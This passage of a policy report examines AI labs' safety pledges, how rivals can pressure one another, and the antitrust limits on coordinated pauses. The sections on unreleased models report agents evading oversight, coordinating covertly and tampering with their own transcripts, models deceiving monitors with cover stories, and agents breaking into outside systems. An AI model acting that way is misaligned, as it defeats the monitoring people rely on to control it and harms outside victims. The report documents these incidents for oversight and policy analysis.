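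Turning the measure into a rule for several labs would be harder. OpenAI tested its models on its own code, which it is unlikely to hand to competitors. Labs would need a common set of text that none of their models had seen in training, and someone would have to keep it secret. The labs would also have to report loss per character, because they divide text into tokens differently. A lab could still make a model much more capable through later training, such as practice on difficult tasks, without improving its predictions of ordinary text. A lab could also withhold its best model, unless evaluators inside the company knew it existed.

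### Why did the labs make these pledges?

Altman was already talking about slowing down in July, and he said in September that pacing had been a main topic inside OpenAI for weeks. His general support for slowing down therefore owes little to Amodei's essay. But his promise about evaluators came within hours of the essay and copied a specific practice, which makes it one of the clearest cases of one AI lab matching another. Two months later, OpenAI delivered something weaker than he had promised. The White House Accord may also have prompted that step, much as the Seoul deadline may explain why several labs published safety frameworks.

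Pressure from employees probably helped bring about the pledges. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and issued a public warning in the same week as Amodei's essay. A lab whose staff had just signed an appeal for pacing had reason to show that it was listening. But most of these employees had asked for government action, which the labs could support without changing what they were building.

Pressure from Congress is at least as good an explanation as peer pressure, since a company that expects regulation can gain by acting first. Berkowitz described a sudden surge of public and congressional anger that week, and wrote that Amodei's essay would have much the same effect as a direct response to Coxon. Anthropic executives followed the essay with calls for legislation.

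The labs made their pledges about seven weeks before the midterm elections, so they may have wanted to look responsible before voters chose a new Congress. OpenAI announced its assessors and Anthropic paused releases after the election, which we might not expect if that had been the only motive. This is only weak evidence against a political motive, because ABC News projected that Democrats had won control of the Senate, and the labs may have wanted to impress the new majority.

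The companies' stock-market plans are harder to match to the timing. OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to sell shares to the public. OpenAI said in September that it would not do so in 2026 while it continued its safety efforts, but Anthropic went ahead in November. Karpf accepts that Amodei's concern is genuine but thinks it comes second to his commercial ambitions, since he was "not worried enough to delay going public". A promise to admit evaluators could reassure investors who feared a scandal, while a real slowdown might have alarmed them. That would help explain why Anthropic promised to admit evaluators but did not promise to limit its speed. Amodei's own explanation, that limits on speed require coordination, would also account for that choice.

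## How far does antitrust law let labs press each other?

Amodei's explanation raises a legal problem, because an agreement between competitors to slow down could be illegal in the United States. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the country's main antitrust law, forbids agreements "in restraint of trade", which courts read as covering only unreasonable restraints. The Justice Department can bring civil or criminal cases. State attorneys general and customers can also sue, and customers who win collect three times their losses.

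### What makes an agreement illegal

A plaintiff first has to show that there was an agreement, so a lab that decides on its own to delay a model doesn't break Section 1, even if its customers wanted the model sooner. But companies can make an illegal agreement without writing anything down, and courts can infer one from how they behave.

The court then usually judges the agreement under the "rule of reason", weighing the harm to competition against benefits such as a better product. But it normally treats agreements to fix prices, divide up customers or limit output as illegal per se, meaning in themselves, without considering the companies' reasons for making them.

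Courts treat agreements to limit output harshly because they have much the same effect as fixing prices. If every baker in a town agrees to bake half as much bread, the price of a loaf will rise even if the bakers never discuss prices. Similarly, an agreement to improve AI models more slowly could leave subscribers paying the same monthly fee for a worse product than they would otherwise have had. In *NCAA v. Board of Regents* (1984), the Supreme Court said that courts ordinarily condemn limits on output "because the probability that these practices are anticompetitive is so high".

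The Court made an exception in that case, however. The NCAA, which runs American college sports, had limited how many football games its members could televise. Sports teams can't sell a contest without agreeing on some rules, so the Court weighed the limit's effects before striking it down. A lab could argue that AI needs common rules too, but labs have sold models for years without agreeing on how fast to improve them.

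*National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978) is a bigger obstacle. An engineers' association had banned its members from bidding against one another on price, arguing that price competition would lead to shoddy and dangerous structures. The Supreme Court called this defence "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Because Congress had decided that competition was good for buyers, the Court held, an industry could not justify restricting it by arguing that it was too dangerous.

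Labs that agreed to slow down would make a similar argument about racing. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, suggests that judges might be more lenient with AI, because the possible harm is catastrophic and would fall largely on people who never bought the product. But he doubts that a lab's lawyers would want to spend years in court finding out. The decision doesn't rule out every safety agreement. Labs that agree on how to report test results, for example, can say that this helps customers compare products, which makes competition work better.

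### From criticism to boycotts

The legal risk depends on what the labs do.

| Conduct | Is there an agreement? | Risk under US antitrust law |
|---|---|---|
| One lab criticises another | No | Very low |
| A lab copies a rival's safeguard by its own choice | No | Low |
| A lab publicly offers to slow down if its rivals do | Possibly, if they respond | Uncertain |
| Labs share findings about dangers | Yes | Low, if they share nothing else |
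| Labs adopt common safety standards | Yes | Low to moderate, depending on the standard |
| Labs jointly refuse to deal with a careless lab | Yes | High |
| Labs agree to pause | Yes | Very high |
| Labs jointly ask for a law | Yes | Very low |

Barak and Marks ran almost no antitrust risk when they criticised xAI. A lab could be sued for defamation or false advertising if it makes false claims about a competitor, so it has reason to make sure its criticism is accurate, but not to withhold it.

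Copying a rival is also legal if each lab makes its own decision. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), customers accused regional telephone companies of agreeing to stay out of one another's territories. The Supreme Court dismissed the suit because each company could have had its own reasons for not expanding. Plaintiffs must allege facts that plausibly suggest an agreement, and similar behaviour alone is not enough.

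Courts consider, among other things, whether a company did something that would have been against its interests unless its rivals did the same. This makes a safeguard riskier to match the more it would hurt a lab that adopted it alone. A lab can easily explain why it would publish a system card by itself. But if several labs slowed down at once, after complaining for years that none of them could slow down alone, a plaintiff could reasonably suspect a deal.

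Public offers are harder to classify. In *Interstate Circuit v. United States* (1939), a cinema chain sent eight film distributors a letter that named all of them as recipients. It asked them to impose conditions on rival cinemas, including a minimum ticket price. The Supreme Court upheld a finding of conspiracy without direct evidence that the distributors had agreed with one another. The Court held it was enough that each distributor joined the plan knowing the others had been invited.

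Felstead reports that Anthropic's research institute wrote in a published essay that it expected the company to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did so too. This is a public offer of sorts, and if no other lab responds, there is no agreement. But the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against an invitation that nobody accepts, using its separate power over unfair methods of competition. In 2006 it settled such a case with Valassis, a publisher of coupon inserts, whose chief executive had used a call with investors to suggest how the company and its only rival could end a price war.

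Courts generally judge exchanges of information under the rule of reason, so whether an exchange is legal depends partly on what the labs share. A warning that a trick defeats weapons filters helps other labs fix their products, while a timetable of future releases could help them avoid competing. Felstead (2026), in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, suggests that OpenAI and Anthropic may have tested only each other's public models in 2025 because they feared regulators. That is a guess, and neither company needed a legal reason to hide its unreleased models from a competitor.

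Courts also apply the rule of reason to standards bodies. A shared test of whether a model can help someone make a pathogen would be an ordinary technical standard, but a rule against releasing any model above a certain score would be closer to a limit on output. Rivals can also abuse the standard-setting process. In *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988), the Supreme Court refused to shield makers of steel electrical conduit from antitrust liability after they packed a fire-safety association's meeting with new members to vote down plastic conduit.

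A joint refusal to deal, or group boycott, is much riskier. A company can usually choose its own customers and suppliers, but companies that jointly refuse to deal with someone may be shutting out a competitor. In *Radiant Burners v. Peoples Gas* (1961), a manufacturer complained that utilities would not supply gas for its heater because a trade association, which claimed to test for safety, had refused the heater its seal of approval. The Supreme Court let the suit go ahead, treating the alleged boycott as illegal per se. The Court has since narrowed that rule, mainly to cases in which the companies control something the target needs to compete.

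Google, Microsoft and Amazon develop AI and also control computing power that other developers rent. If they jointly refused to rent it to a lab that skipped its safety tests, they could hurt that lab far more than critical posts would, but they would also risk an antitrust lawsuit. The law therefore lets labs criticize each other publicly but restricts some of their strongest sanctions.

### Asking the government together

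Competitors can legally lobby together for a law. In *Eastern Railroad Presidents Conference v. Noerr Motor Freight* (1961), railways had campaigned for laws that would hurt trucking companies. The Supreme Court held that the Sherman Act doesn't apply to genuine attempts to influence legislation, even if those making them hope to harm their competitors. Labs can therefore jointly lobby for compulsory testing or limits on how fast they develop AI.

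Labs can't use a joint pause to pressure the government, though. In 1983, lawyers in Washington, D.C., who defended poor people at public expense stopped taking new cases until the city raised their fees. The Supreme Court ruled in *FTC v. Superior Court Trial Lawyers Association* (1990) that the boycott was illegal per se. The lawyers could have lobbied together for higher pay, but they could not agree to withhold their services until they got it. Labs that agreed to stop releasing models until Congress regulated them would have a similar problem, although they would not be asking for money.

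### Four ways to organise a pause

In 2023, the AI governance researchers Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed a scheme for coordinated pausing. Testers check each frontier model for dangerous abilities. If a model fails, its developer stops training and releasing that model and similar ones, and other developers are told to do the same with comparable models. The developers also hold back related research. They then investigate the danger, add safeguards, and resume work once the models meet agreed safety thresholds.

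Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, compares the legal risk of four versions.

| Version | What holds labs to it | Felstead's view of the antitrust risk |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | Public pressure | Little, if each lab really decides alone |
| Pausing agreement | A contract between the labs | Considerable, because a court could treat it as an illegal limit on output |
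| Mutual auditor | Each lab's separate contract with the same auditor | Easier to defend, but still risky |
| Pausing requirement | A law | None from obeying the law |

With a mutual auditor, competing labs would not contract with each other directly. But each lab would promise the auditor that it would pause if another lab's model failed, so the labs would still be limiting their output together. Felstead thinks that an independent auditor using objective tests would give the labs a reasonable argument for applying the rule of reason. He also raises the possibility of treating the auditor as a standards body.

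METR and the other evaluators working inside labs don't fit this version, because they report on a lab's risks but can't stop work at its competitors. Anthropic and OpenAI would come much closer to fitting it if each promised to slow down whenever METR found a dangerous ability in the other's models.

Voluntary pausing is the purest form of peer pressure, and legally the safest form that doesn't need a new law. It is also the easiest to abandon. To make a pause last, labs would want to write down what triggers it, tell one another when a model fails, check that everyone has stopped, and punish any lab that hasn't. Felstead points out that these measures would help a plaintiff prove that the labs had an agreement and what its terms were.

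Antitrust law makes it especially awkward for labs to check on each other. Fudenberg and Koh's model suggests that some slowdowns can survive only if each firm can see the other's progress soon enough. Labs would therefore need to exchange timely information about their training, which a court could see as policing a cartel. Penalties are also difficult. If each lab deposited $1 billion with a third party and forfeited it for breaking the pause, the deposit would be strong evidence of an agreement. If that agreement was illegal, a court would probably refuse to enforce the forfeit.

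Legal risk also makes restraint less worthwhile. In the earlier example of the cooperation formula, a lab got 10 points if both labs were careful and, because of criticism, only 7 if it alone was careless. Care was the better choice if the other lab was more than about 57 percent likely to be careful. If the labs need an agreement to be careful, it may carry a legal cost that a lab avoids by staying out and continuing to race. An expected cost of 2 points raises the threshold to 80 percent, and with a cost of 3 points, care is never the better choice.

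The damages could be large. If a court found that an agreed slowdown had made 20 million subscriptions worth $2 a month less for a year, the subscribers' loss would be $480 million, which would be tripled to $1.44 billion. The subscribers could collect the whole amount from any one of the labs in the agreement.

A lab can create antitrust risk with a promise about its own conduct. OpenAI's charter commits it to stop competing with another project, and start assisting it, if the project is safety-conscious and close to building AGI. Felstead notes that OpenAI could stop competing on its own, but would presumably need the other project's consent to assist it. The two would then have an agreement under which one competitor stopped competing. He doubts this will ever happen, because the charter does not define a safety-conscious project or specify how close to AGI it must be.

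### Buist v. Anthropic

The labs' September pledges led to a lawsuit within a week. On 18 September 2026, four paying users of AI models sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in federal court in Northern California, accusing them of illegally agreeing to slow improvements to competing products. Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'* reports that the plaintiffs live in Florida and California. They want to represent everyone in the country who pays for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026).

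The plaintiffs treat Amodei's essay of 12 September as an offer, and the replies from Altman, Musk and Hassabis that day as acceptance. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that they rely on public statements and press reports, not leaked documents or secret witnesses. They say the companies' agreement was "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public". They ask for triple damages, a court order against the conduct, and a jury trial.

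The plaintiffs also cite Amodei's request for an antitrust waiver and Altman's reply that OpenAI wouldn't wait for one. Stan reports that the day after that reply, OpenAI's head of policy, Chris Lehane, said joint work between OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had begun weeks earlier. The plaintiffs argue that Amodei's request shows the companies knew they were coordinating, and that going ahead without a waiver shows intent. If courts accept this reasoning, a lab that is unsure whether a safety measure is legal will face less legal risk if it doesn't ask in public.

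The plaintiffs' lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, argues that private agreements between profit-seeking companies are themselves dangerous, because AI could escape human control if such companies are in charge of safety. The plaintiffs do not object to the companies asking for regulation or an exemption. They also do not allege that the safety concerns are fake, and under the Professional Engineers decision they may not need to.

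None of the four companies had replied when the Associated Press asked for comment the day after the filing. They have several possible defences:

- Praising a proposal is different from agreeing to carry it out. Of the three who replied to Amodei, only Altman promised anything specific, and that was about outside evaluators.
- No company named a speed, a date or a model it would hold back, so it is hard to say what the agreement required.
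- Much of Amodei's essay was a request for government action, which the law protects.
- Subscribers may have lost nothing, since OpenAI and Anthropic went on releasing better models that autumn.

The last defence would be embarrassing, because the companies would be arguing in court that their call for a slowdown had no effect. It also might not defeat the whole case. An agreement that is illegal per se is illegal even if nobody carries it out, but customers seeking damages would have to show that it caused them a loss, and those seeking an order against future conduct would have to show a threat of loss.

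Lehane's statement may be the plaintiffs' best evidence, since it suggests private contact as well as public praise. But the several weeks of joint work could have been about sharing safety findings, which is much easier to defend. On the public statements alone, the case that the labs agreed to slow down looks weak. It would look stronger if they had promised the specific limit on speed that safety advocates wanted, one that outsiders could check.

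### Should labs get an exemption?

Companies have had less official guidance about working with competitors since December 2024, when the FTC and the Justice Department withdrew their joint guidelines from 2000. The guidelines had described "safety zones" for collaborations unlikely to harm competition. The agencies considered the guidelines outdated, but Andrew Ferguson, then a commissioner and now the FTC's chair, voted against withdrawing them. In early 2026 the agencies opened a public inquiry into replacing them. According to Felstead, several respondents wanted protection for joint safety work between AI labs.

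Amodei proposed a waiver limited to certain conversations. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies have since asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown. By calling the request "moat-digging", the administration was suggesting that the labs wanted to protect their own position by keeping competitors out. Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reports that Ferguson also questioned the sincerity of companies that ask for more safety regulation while seeking permission to agree on limits among themselves.

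Some members of Congress had begun work on an antitrust exemption before the September pledges. Senators had at one stage secured a narrow exemption in the annual defence bill, according to Gold's *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (2026). In July, Republican Jim Banks and Democrat Adam Schiff introduced a separate bill, the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (U.S. Senate, 2026). Banks's office presented it as a defence against Chinese espionage (*Sens. Banks and Schiff Introduce Bill to Help American AI Companies*, 2026).

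The text covers much more than espionage. Besides sharing information, companies could agree to delay or limit the training, development or release of AI to reduce listed risks. These include weapons, attacks on critical infrastructure, loss of human control and some forms of self-improving AI. Before starting, the companies would have to tell the Justice Department in writing which risk they were addressing and what they planned to restrict, but they wouldn't need its approval.

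A company relying on this protection would still have to defend itself in court and prove that it acted in good faith and that no more than an "insubstantial part" of its action had another purpose. Labs could find this difficult, because slowing down together might also save them a lot of money on computing power. The attorney general could also ask a court to stop an agreement that was likely to increase the overall risk from AI, for instance by letting a foreign competitor take the lead.

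The U.S. Senate bill and its summary don't quite match on boycotts. The *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act One Pager* (2026), from Senator Adam Schiff's office, lists boycotts among the things that would stay illegal. But in the bill's text, the clause ruling out boycotts and price-fixing applies only to the exemption for sharing information. A separate exemption covers agreements to limit AI, and it has no such clause. Three cloud companies that refused to rent chips to a careless lab could therefore argue that they were limiting the development of dangerous AI. They might well lose, but Congress could remove the doubt by applying the clause to both exemptions.

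The companies' notices to the Justice Department would also be confidential. This would help labs describe a dangerous ability without publicising it, but outsiders might not know about a pause and so could not criticise a lab for breaking it.

Representative Bob Latta had proposed a similar exemption in June, in the House Rules Committee's *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026). His version would have given the government more control. Companies would also have had to notify the FTC, and either agency could have removed their protection if it decided they were acting in bad faith or being unreasonably anticompetitive.

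Supporters of an exemption argue mainly that legal uncertainty stops labs from doing useful things that courts would probably allow. An article in Just Security, a law and policy journal, supports the Banks and Schiff bill, arguing that AI is moving too fast for slow or rigid arrangements. A researcher who finds a flaw in one company's model may need to warn others at once. Congress set a precedent in 2015 when it exempted the sharing of information about cyber threats. But that law doesn't cover agreements to stop developing a product, so it is a precedent for only part of the bill.

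Others think labs already have enough freedom. Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, argues that existing routes leave more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) reports the views of antitrust experts, most of whom opposed an exemption but thought guidance from the agencies would help. Several suggested business review letters, in which the Justice Department tells companies whether it would challenge a specific plan. One expert objected that agencies shouldn't weigh safety against competition at all, and that the Professional Engineers decision might forbid them to.

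The experts' approach looks adequate for sharing findings and setting standards, but less convincing for an agreed pause. A favourable letter would set out what the Justice Department intended to do, but state attorneys general and private customers could still sue. The existing law that protects joint research guarantees companies the rule of reason and can limit damages to actual losses, but it wouldn't help either, because it excludes agreements that restrict output. Felstead suggests amending the law to allow temporary, reviewable limits in response to specific dangers, such as a newly discovered ability.

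The administration's suspicion has some basis. One of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce experts noted that industries have long set anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Established labs can afford expensive tests that a new company can't, and an agreed slowdown would let them spend less on racing while still charging customers. But a pause among today's leaders would also give everyone else time to catch up, so the suspicion fits shared standards that newcomers can't afford better than it fits a short pause.

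Congress could avoid much of the dispute by requiring labs to stop at certain danger thresholds. Labs that obey a law aren't conspiring. A law would also bind a lab that wanted to keep racing, while an antitrust exemption would only permit willing labs to cooperate. Felstead calls such legislation the cleanest solution but the least likely in the near term.

### European rules

An American exemption wouldn't protect labs from European competition law. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union covers "concerted practices" as well as agreements, so it can apply to coordination looser than a contract. The article also mentions limits on technical development. The European Commission can fine a company up to 10 percent of its worldwide annual turnover.

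In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to clean diesel exhaust better than the law required. Daimler escaped a fine because it had revealed the arrangement. The Commission treated the agreement as a cartel even though the carmakers had not fixed prices. An AI pause would aim to prevent harm, whereas the carmakers held back a technology that reduced it, but both involve competitors agreeing to limit technical progress.

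Companies can defend an agreement under Article 101 by proving that it meets four conditions. It must improve products or promote progress, give consumers a fair share of the benefit, restrict competition no more than necessary, and leave real competition in place. Joint safety research could meet these conditions fairly easily. A pause would be harder to defend because it would delay new products, and the Commission, as quoted by Felstead, lists "a quicker launch" of new products among the benefits it expects from joint research.

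## Which conduct and which companies can rivals not reach?

Antitrust law lets labs criticise one another, but a lab can only criticise what it knows about. It can test any model a competitor sells and read anything the competitor publishes, but much of what makes a lab careful or careless happens where its rivals can't see it.

| | What a rival can see | What it usually can't see |
|---|---|---|
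| Models | How released models behave | How the lab uses models it hasn't released |
| Testing | Results in a system card | How long the tests took, and which ones the lab skipped |
| Security | Announced measures and disclosed breaches | Whether the measures would stop a capable thief |
| Training | Methods the lab describes | Whether the lab carried on after a warning sign |

Unreleased models are the most important gap in what rivals can reach, because a lab uses its strongest model for its own research before anyone else can use it. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) warn in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that a company could automate much of its AI research without outsiders noticing. The paper's 22 authors include Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. Anthropic reported that AI completed 26 percent of the company's research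 and development work in August 2026 with only high-level human supervision, up from 1 percent in March. Competitors know this only because Anthropic published it. Chan and colleagues describe such voluntary reporting as incomplete and uneven, and they think existing laws either cover internal research poorly or don't specify what companies should measure.

### Safeguards switched off

Alan Chan and his co-author Sam Manning, both of GovAI, made a more immediate complaint to reporters in Washington on 29 September, the day after the paper came out. *'We can't trust them completely'* (Gioino, 2026) quotes Chan as saying that models inside the labs hadn't necessarily gone through much safety testing and that "internal safeguards have not been deployed". He also suspected that published test results didn't always reflect how labs had used the models. He thought missing safeguards might have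 contributed to recent incidents, though he didn't name one.

OpenAI and Anthropic have both described such incidents. Gioino reports that OpenAI acknowledged deliberately leaving safeguards off for the test that led to the Hugging Face attack. Anthropic disclosed in July that Claude models had broken into the real systems of three organisations during tests, while running without the monitoring and filters it uses on public versions.

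A lab has a good reason to switch off some safeguards in a hacking test, since a model that refuses to attack reveals little about how well it could. The more serious failures were in containing and monitoring the agents, and no competitor could have complained about them at the time. According to Chan and colleagues, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to work in isolation coordinated through a makeshift message board and tried to tamper with their own transcripts. Gioino adds that the agents had passed notes to one another for months and that OpenAI's monitoring failed to flag this.

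Secrecy also weakens the norms that rivals can monitor. Labs publish a system card when they release a model, so a lab that doesn't release its best models can follow this norm without disclosing anything about them. Withholding models may become more common. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, reports a debate at both companies over whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. Anthropic's spokesperson told Mills, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe."

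### How outsiders find out anyway

The best reply is that labs are bad at keeping secrets. Mills spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with the debates at OpenAI and Anthropic, and they said many employees no longer believed the strongest internal models could be released safely. They described models that hid their reasoning or wrote a misleading "cover story" for the people monitoring them. The sources are anonymous, and Mills doesn't say which company's models did what, so a rival could not base a specific accusation on the article. But neither company disputed the account in the replies Mills quotes. OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow releases, and Anthropic said it had delayed training a recent model to improve security.

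Employees who talk about their company's conduct take a risk. The Future of Life Institute found in 2025 that, of the companies it assessed, only OpenAI had published its full whistleblowing policy, and only after the press revealed clauses that severely restricted criticism of the company. A researcher who moves to a rival lab knows a lot about her old employer, but she may have signed a confidentiality agreement.

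Outside testers have usually worked through the same kind of interface as customers, so they can examine the model but not how the lab uses it. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams et al., 2026) describes two early exceptions. In March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks trying to defeat part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its own agents, and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. That summer, METR and Redwood Research, another safety research group, spent six days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face attack. They could not query the model involved, and they had so much material that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable. Amodei and Altman made their promises about embedded evaluators only after these two visits.

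Victims can also expose a lab. Hugging Face disclosed that an autonomous agent had attacked it. But victims learn about a lab's carelessness only after it has caused harm outside the lab.

These sources raise the chance of exposure mostly for large failures. Several employees may talk about a model that deceives its monitors, but few will risk their jobs to reveal that a lab spent four days on a test that needed ten. In the earlier example, where skipping a safety step was worth 100 to a lab, a sanction had to exceed 333 if outsiders noticed three omissions in ten. It would have to exceed 2,000 if they noticed only one in twenty.

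### Companies with little to lose

Barak and Marks criticised xAI, which competes with their employers for researchers and customers. A Chinese developer, by contrast, hires mostly in China, sells largely to Chinese customers and answers to the Chinese government. Anthropic doesn't sell to companies based in China, so it can't put pressure on them by cutting off sales.

Chinese labs also have reasons to resent advice from American ones. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026), an account of the World AI Conference in Shanghai, describes export controls and blacklists as the main Chinese grievance against the United States. Several people there argued that American limits on computing power could make AI less safe, because they leave Chinese labs with fewer resources for testing.

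Many leading Chinese models are open-weight, meaning anyone can download, run or modify them. Rivals can examine these models more freely than closed ones because they don't need the developer's permission. But the developer can't withdraw the copies people already have or stop people from removing the safeguards, so criticism after release can improve only the next model.

Open-weight models are close behind the leaders. A May 2026 estimate cited by Chan and colleagues put the gap at four months. Sebastian Raschka calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) that the best open-weight model on 3 December, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models. The research group Epoch AI estimated in October that the gap in cybersecurity was six to seven months. The labs' unreleased models are further ahead.

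If every closed lab blocked some dangerous kind of help and no open-weight developer did, a determined criminal would, on these figures, have to wait perhaps three to seven months for it. That delay is useful if software companies use it to fix their products, but it is much less than permanent protection.

The problem also exists outside China. When Mistral, a French company, released its first model in 2023, critics found that it would give detailed instructions for making a bomb, which the leading American chatbots refused to do. Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, told Sifted, "It was not a mistake," and compared AI models to a programming language, which people can use to write malware as well as ordinary software. Mistral has no plans to slow down, and it came last in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026*.

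Some customers want fewer safeguards, sometimes for legitimate reasons. Fortune reported that Hugging Face turned to Chinese open-source AI to fend off the July attack after the guardrails on American models hindered its defence. A company in that position is unlikely to punish a developer for leaving guardrails out.

### Safety promises in China

Chinese companies have nonetheless made safety promises. In December 2024, DeepSeek and sixteen others signed commitments that closely resembled those from Seoul, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). They promised to search their models for severe threats, be open about what the models could and couldn't do, and create security teams. Thirteen Chinese companies have also signed commitments on the safety of AI agents, according to *AI Safety in China #26* from Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that works on AI safety.

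Chinese companies have signed safety commitments more readily than they have fulfilled them. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* reports that DeepSeek did not take part when companies renewed the 2024 commitments the following year, and that none of the Chinese companies that had signed the Seoul commitments had fulfilled them by then. The state-backed Shanghai AI Lab was an encouraging exception, as it worked with Concordia AI on a risk framework and published the results of its own tests. Safety norms can evidently reach China, but in these cases companies seem to be adopting an international text more than responding to a rival's criticism.

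The Future of Life Institute warned readers of its 2025 index against judging Chinese companies too simply by their grades. It gave DeepSeek and Zhipu AI failing grades partly because they neglected self-governance and information-sharing, which are much less prominent in Chinese corporate culture. China also already regulates AI, so its companies rely less on self-governance. In April 2026, for example, ten Chinese government bodies issued measures requiring companies to set up ethics committees to review AI projects, according to Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*.

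This is a fair defence of companies that publish little, but Chinese regulation doesn't replace everything peers might demand. Asia Society found that Chinese frontier labs generally treat safety as a matter of compliance, while the authorities focus on information security and politically acceptable content. The authorities pay less attention to catastrophic misuse or loss of control, so a lab that does only what they ask may neglect the dangers that most worry its American rivals.

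### Is the safety talk sincere?

Some companies reject the criticism because they distrust the critics. Uljan Sharka runs Domyn, the company the EU chose to build an open-source frontier model for Europe. On 28 September 2026, he called OpenAI and Anthropic's safety concerns "a big lie that is driving an unreasonable conversation" (VandeHei, 2026, *Europe's $2B AI upstart says OpenAI, Anthropic are lying about safety*). He argued that the technology had plateaued, that the labs were training their agents to behave alarmingly, and that they talked of doom to support their valuations and gain time.

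Mensch made a different accusation the next day, telling CNBC that the American safety debate was "a cover for the negligence of some of our competitors" (Constantin, 2026, *'A cover for the negligence'*). He said that companies need systems to contain AI agents, and that Mistral gives its business customers ways to monitor theirs.

METR's measurements and the proof of the Riemann hypothesis show that Sharka is wrong about the plateau. His claim about faked autonomy is also hard to reconcile with the Hugging Face attack, which the victim reported and outside investigators examined. OpenAI and Anthropic replied that their fears came from private tests and models Sharka had never seen. That is probably true, but it can't persuade anyone else who hasn't seen them. Honest labs can't prove that their warnings are justified if they keep the evidence secret, and secrecy also protects careless labs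 from criticism.

Mensch has a stronger case, because the labs' own disclosures show they failed to contain their agents. But a lab can be negligent and worried at the same time. The day before he spoke, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because it did not meet the company's safety standards. A company that only wanted a cover story could have found one that cost less than a cancelled release, although OpenAI was selling GPT-6.2 Astra by November.

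Several people with no obvious commercial reason to exaggerate share the labs' concerns. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the field's most eminent researchers, are among the academics who signed the paper with Chan and colleagues. Karpf and Zarkesh are critical of Anthropic but don't think Amodei is faking his concern. The employees who spoke to Mills feared that their own executives would put profits before safety, which a marketing department would have no good reason to ask them to say. That is evidence against the "coordinated campaign" of fearmongering that Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, has complained of.

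Sincere people can still favour rules that suit them. David Sacks told technology companies only to stop pretending that their motives were "purely altruistic", so their motives could still be partly altruistic.

### Can a safety norm keep competitors out?

Mensch argued in June that OpenAI and Anthropic wanted regulation to stop competitors from catching up, according to franceinfo's *Solidifier des monopoles* (2026). Stokel-Walker points out in *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* (2026) that the big American labs are warning of danger just as cheaper Chinese open-weight models take business from them. The administration raised a similar suspicion when AI companies asked for an antitrust exemption.

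A norm can hurt small companies even if its supporters mean well. Suppose customers come to expect $20 million of safety testing for each new model. A lab with $20 billion in annual revenue would spend 0.1 percent of it on testing each model, while a lab with $100 million would spend 20 percent. Other norms could exclude open-weight developers of any size. If labs are expected to monitor how people use their models and cut off those who misuse them, a developer that publishes its model for download can't comply.

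Peer criticism can keep a company out of the market only when large customers, cloud providers or governments start to insist on the practice that rivals are calling for. These groups could reduce the harm to newcomers by expecting the most from the most capable developers. Chan and colleagues suggest the same approach for regulation, with the strictest reporting and auditing rules applying to companies whose systems are at the frontier of AI research or exceed some threshold of ability. They also warn that badly designed controls could let a government slow every company except one it favoured.

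This would answer much of the complaint from a company like Domyn, but less of that from open-weight developers near the frontier. Kimi K3.1 Pro is only about three months behind, so its developer could hardly claim to be too small to matter. Companies that sell cheaper models with fewer safeguards also have as much to gain from dismissing safety norms as the American labs have from promoting them.

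### When to believe an accusation

A company that gains from damaging its competitors will be tempted to criticise them whether or not they deserve it. In an example with invented numbers, a reader thinks a lab is equally likely to be careful or careless. A rival would criticise the lab 90 percent of the time if it were careless and 60 percent if it were careful. The criticism should raise the reader's estimate of the chance of carelessness only from 50 to 60 percent.

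If speaking out is risky, fewer people will do it without good reason. Suppose an employee who would risk her job by complaining about her lab would complain half the time if the lab were careless, but only 10 percent of the time if it were careful. Her complaint should raise a reader's estimate that the lab is careless from 50 percent to about 83 percent.

An accusation can also earn belief if other people can check it, or if the accuser accepts the same standard.

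| Accusation | Cost to the accuser | Can outsiders check it? | Does the accuser meet the same standard? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marks: xAI released Grok 4 without a system card | Small | Yes | Largely, since Anthropic publishes system cards |
| Mensch: American labs were negligent | Small | Partly, from the incidents they disclosed | Doubtful, since Mistral came last in the safety index |
| Sharka: American labs are lying about safety | Small | The plateau, yes; the motives, no | Unclear |
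| Mills's sources: some unreleased models are too dangerous to release | Possibly their jobs | Not without access to the models | They are criticising their own companies |

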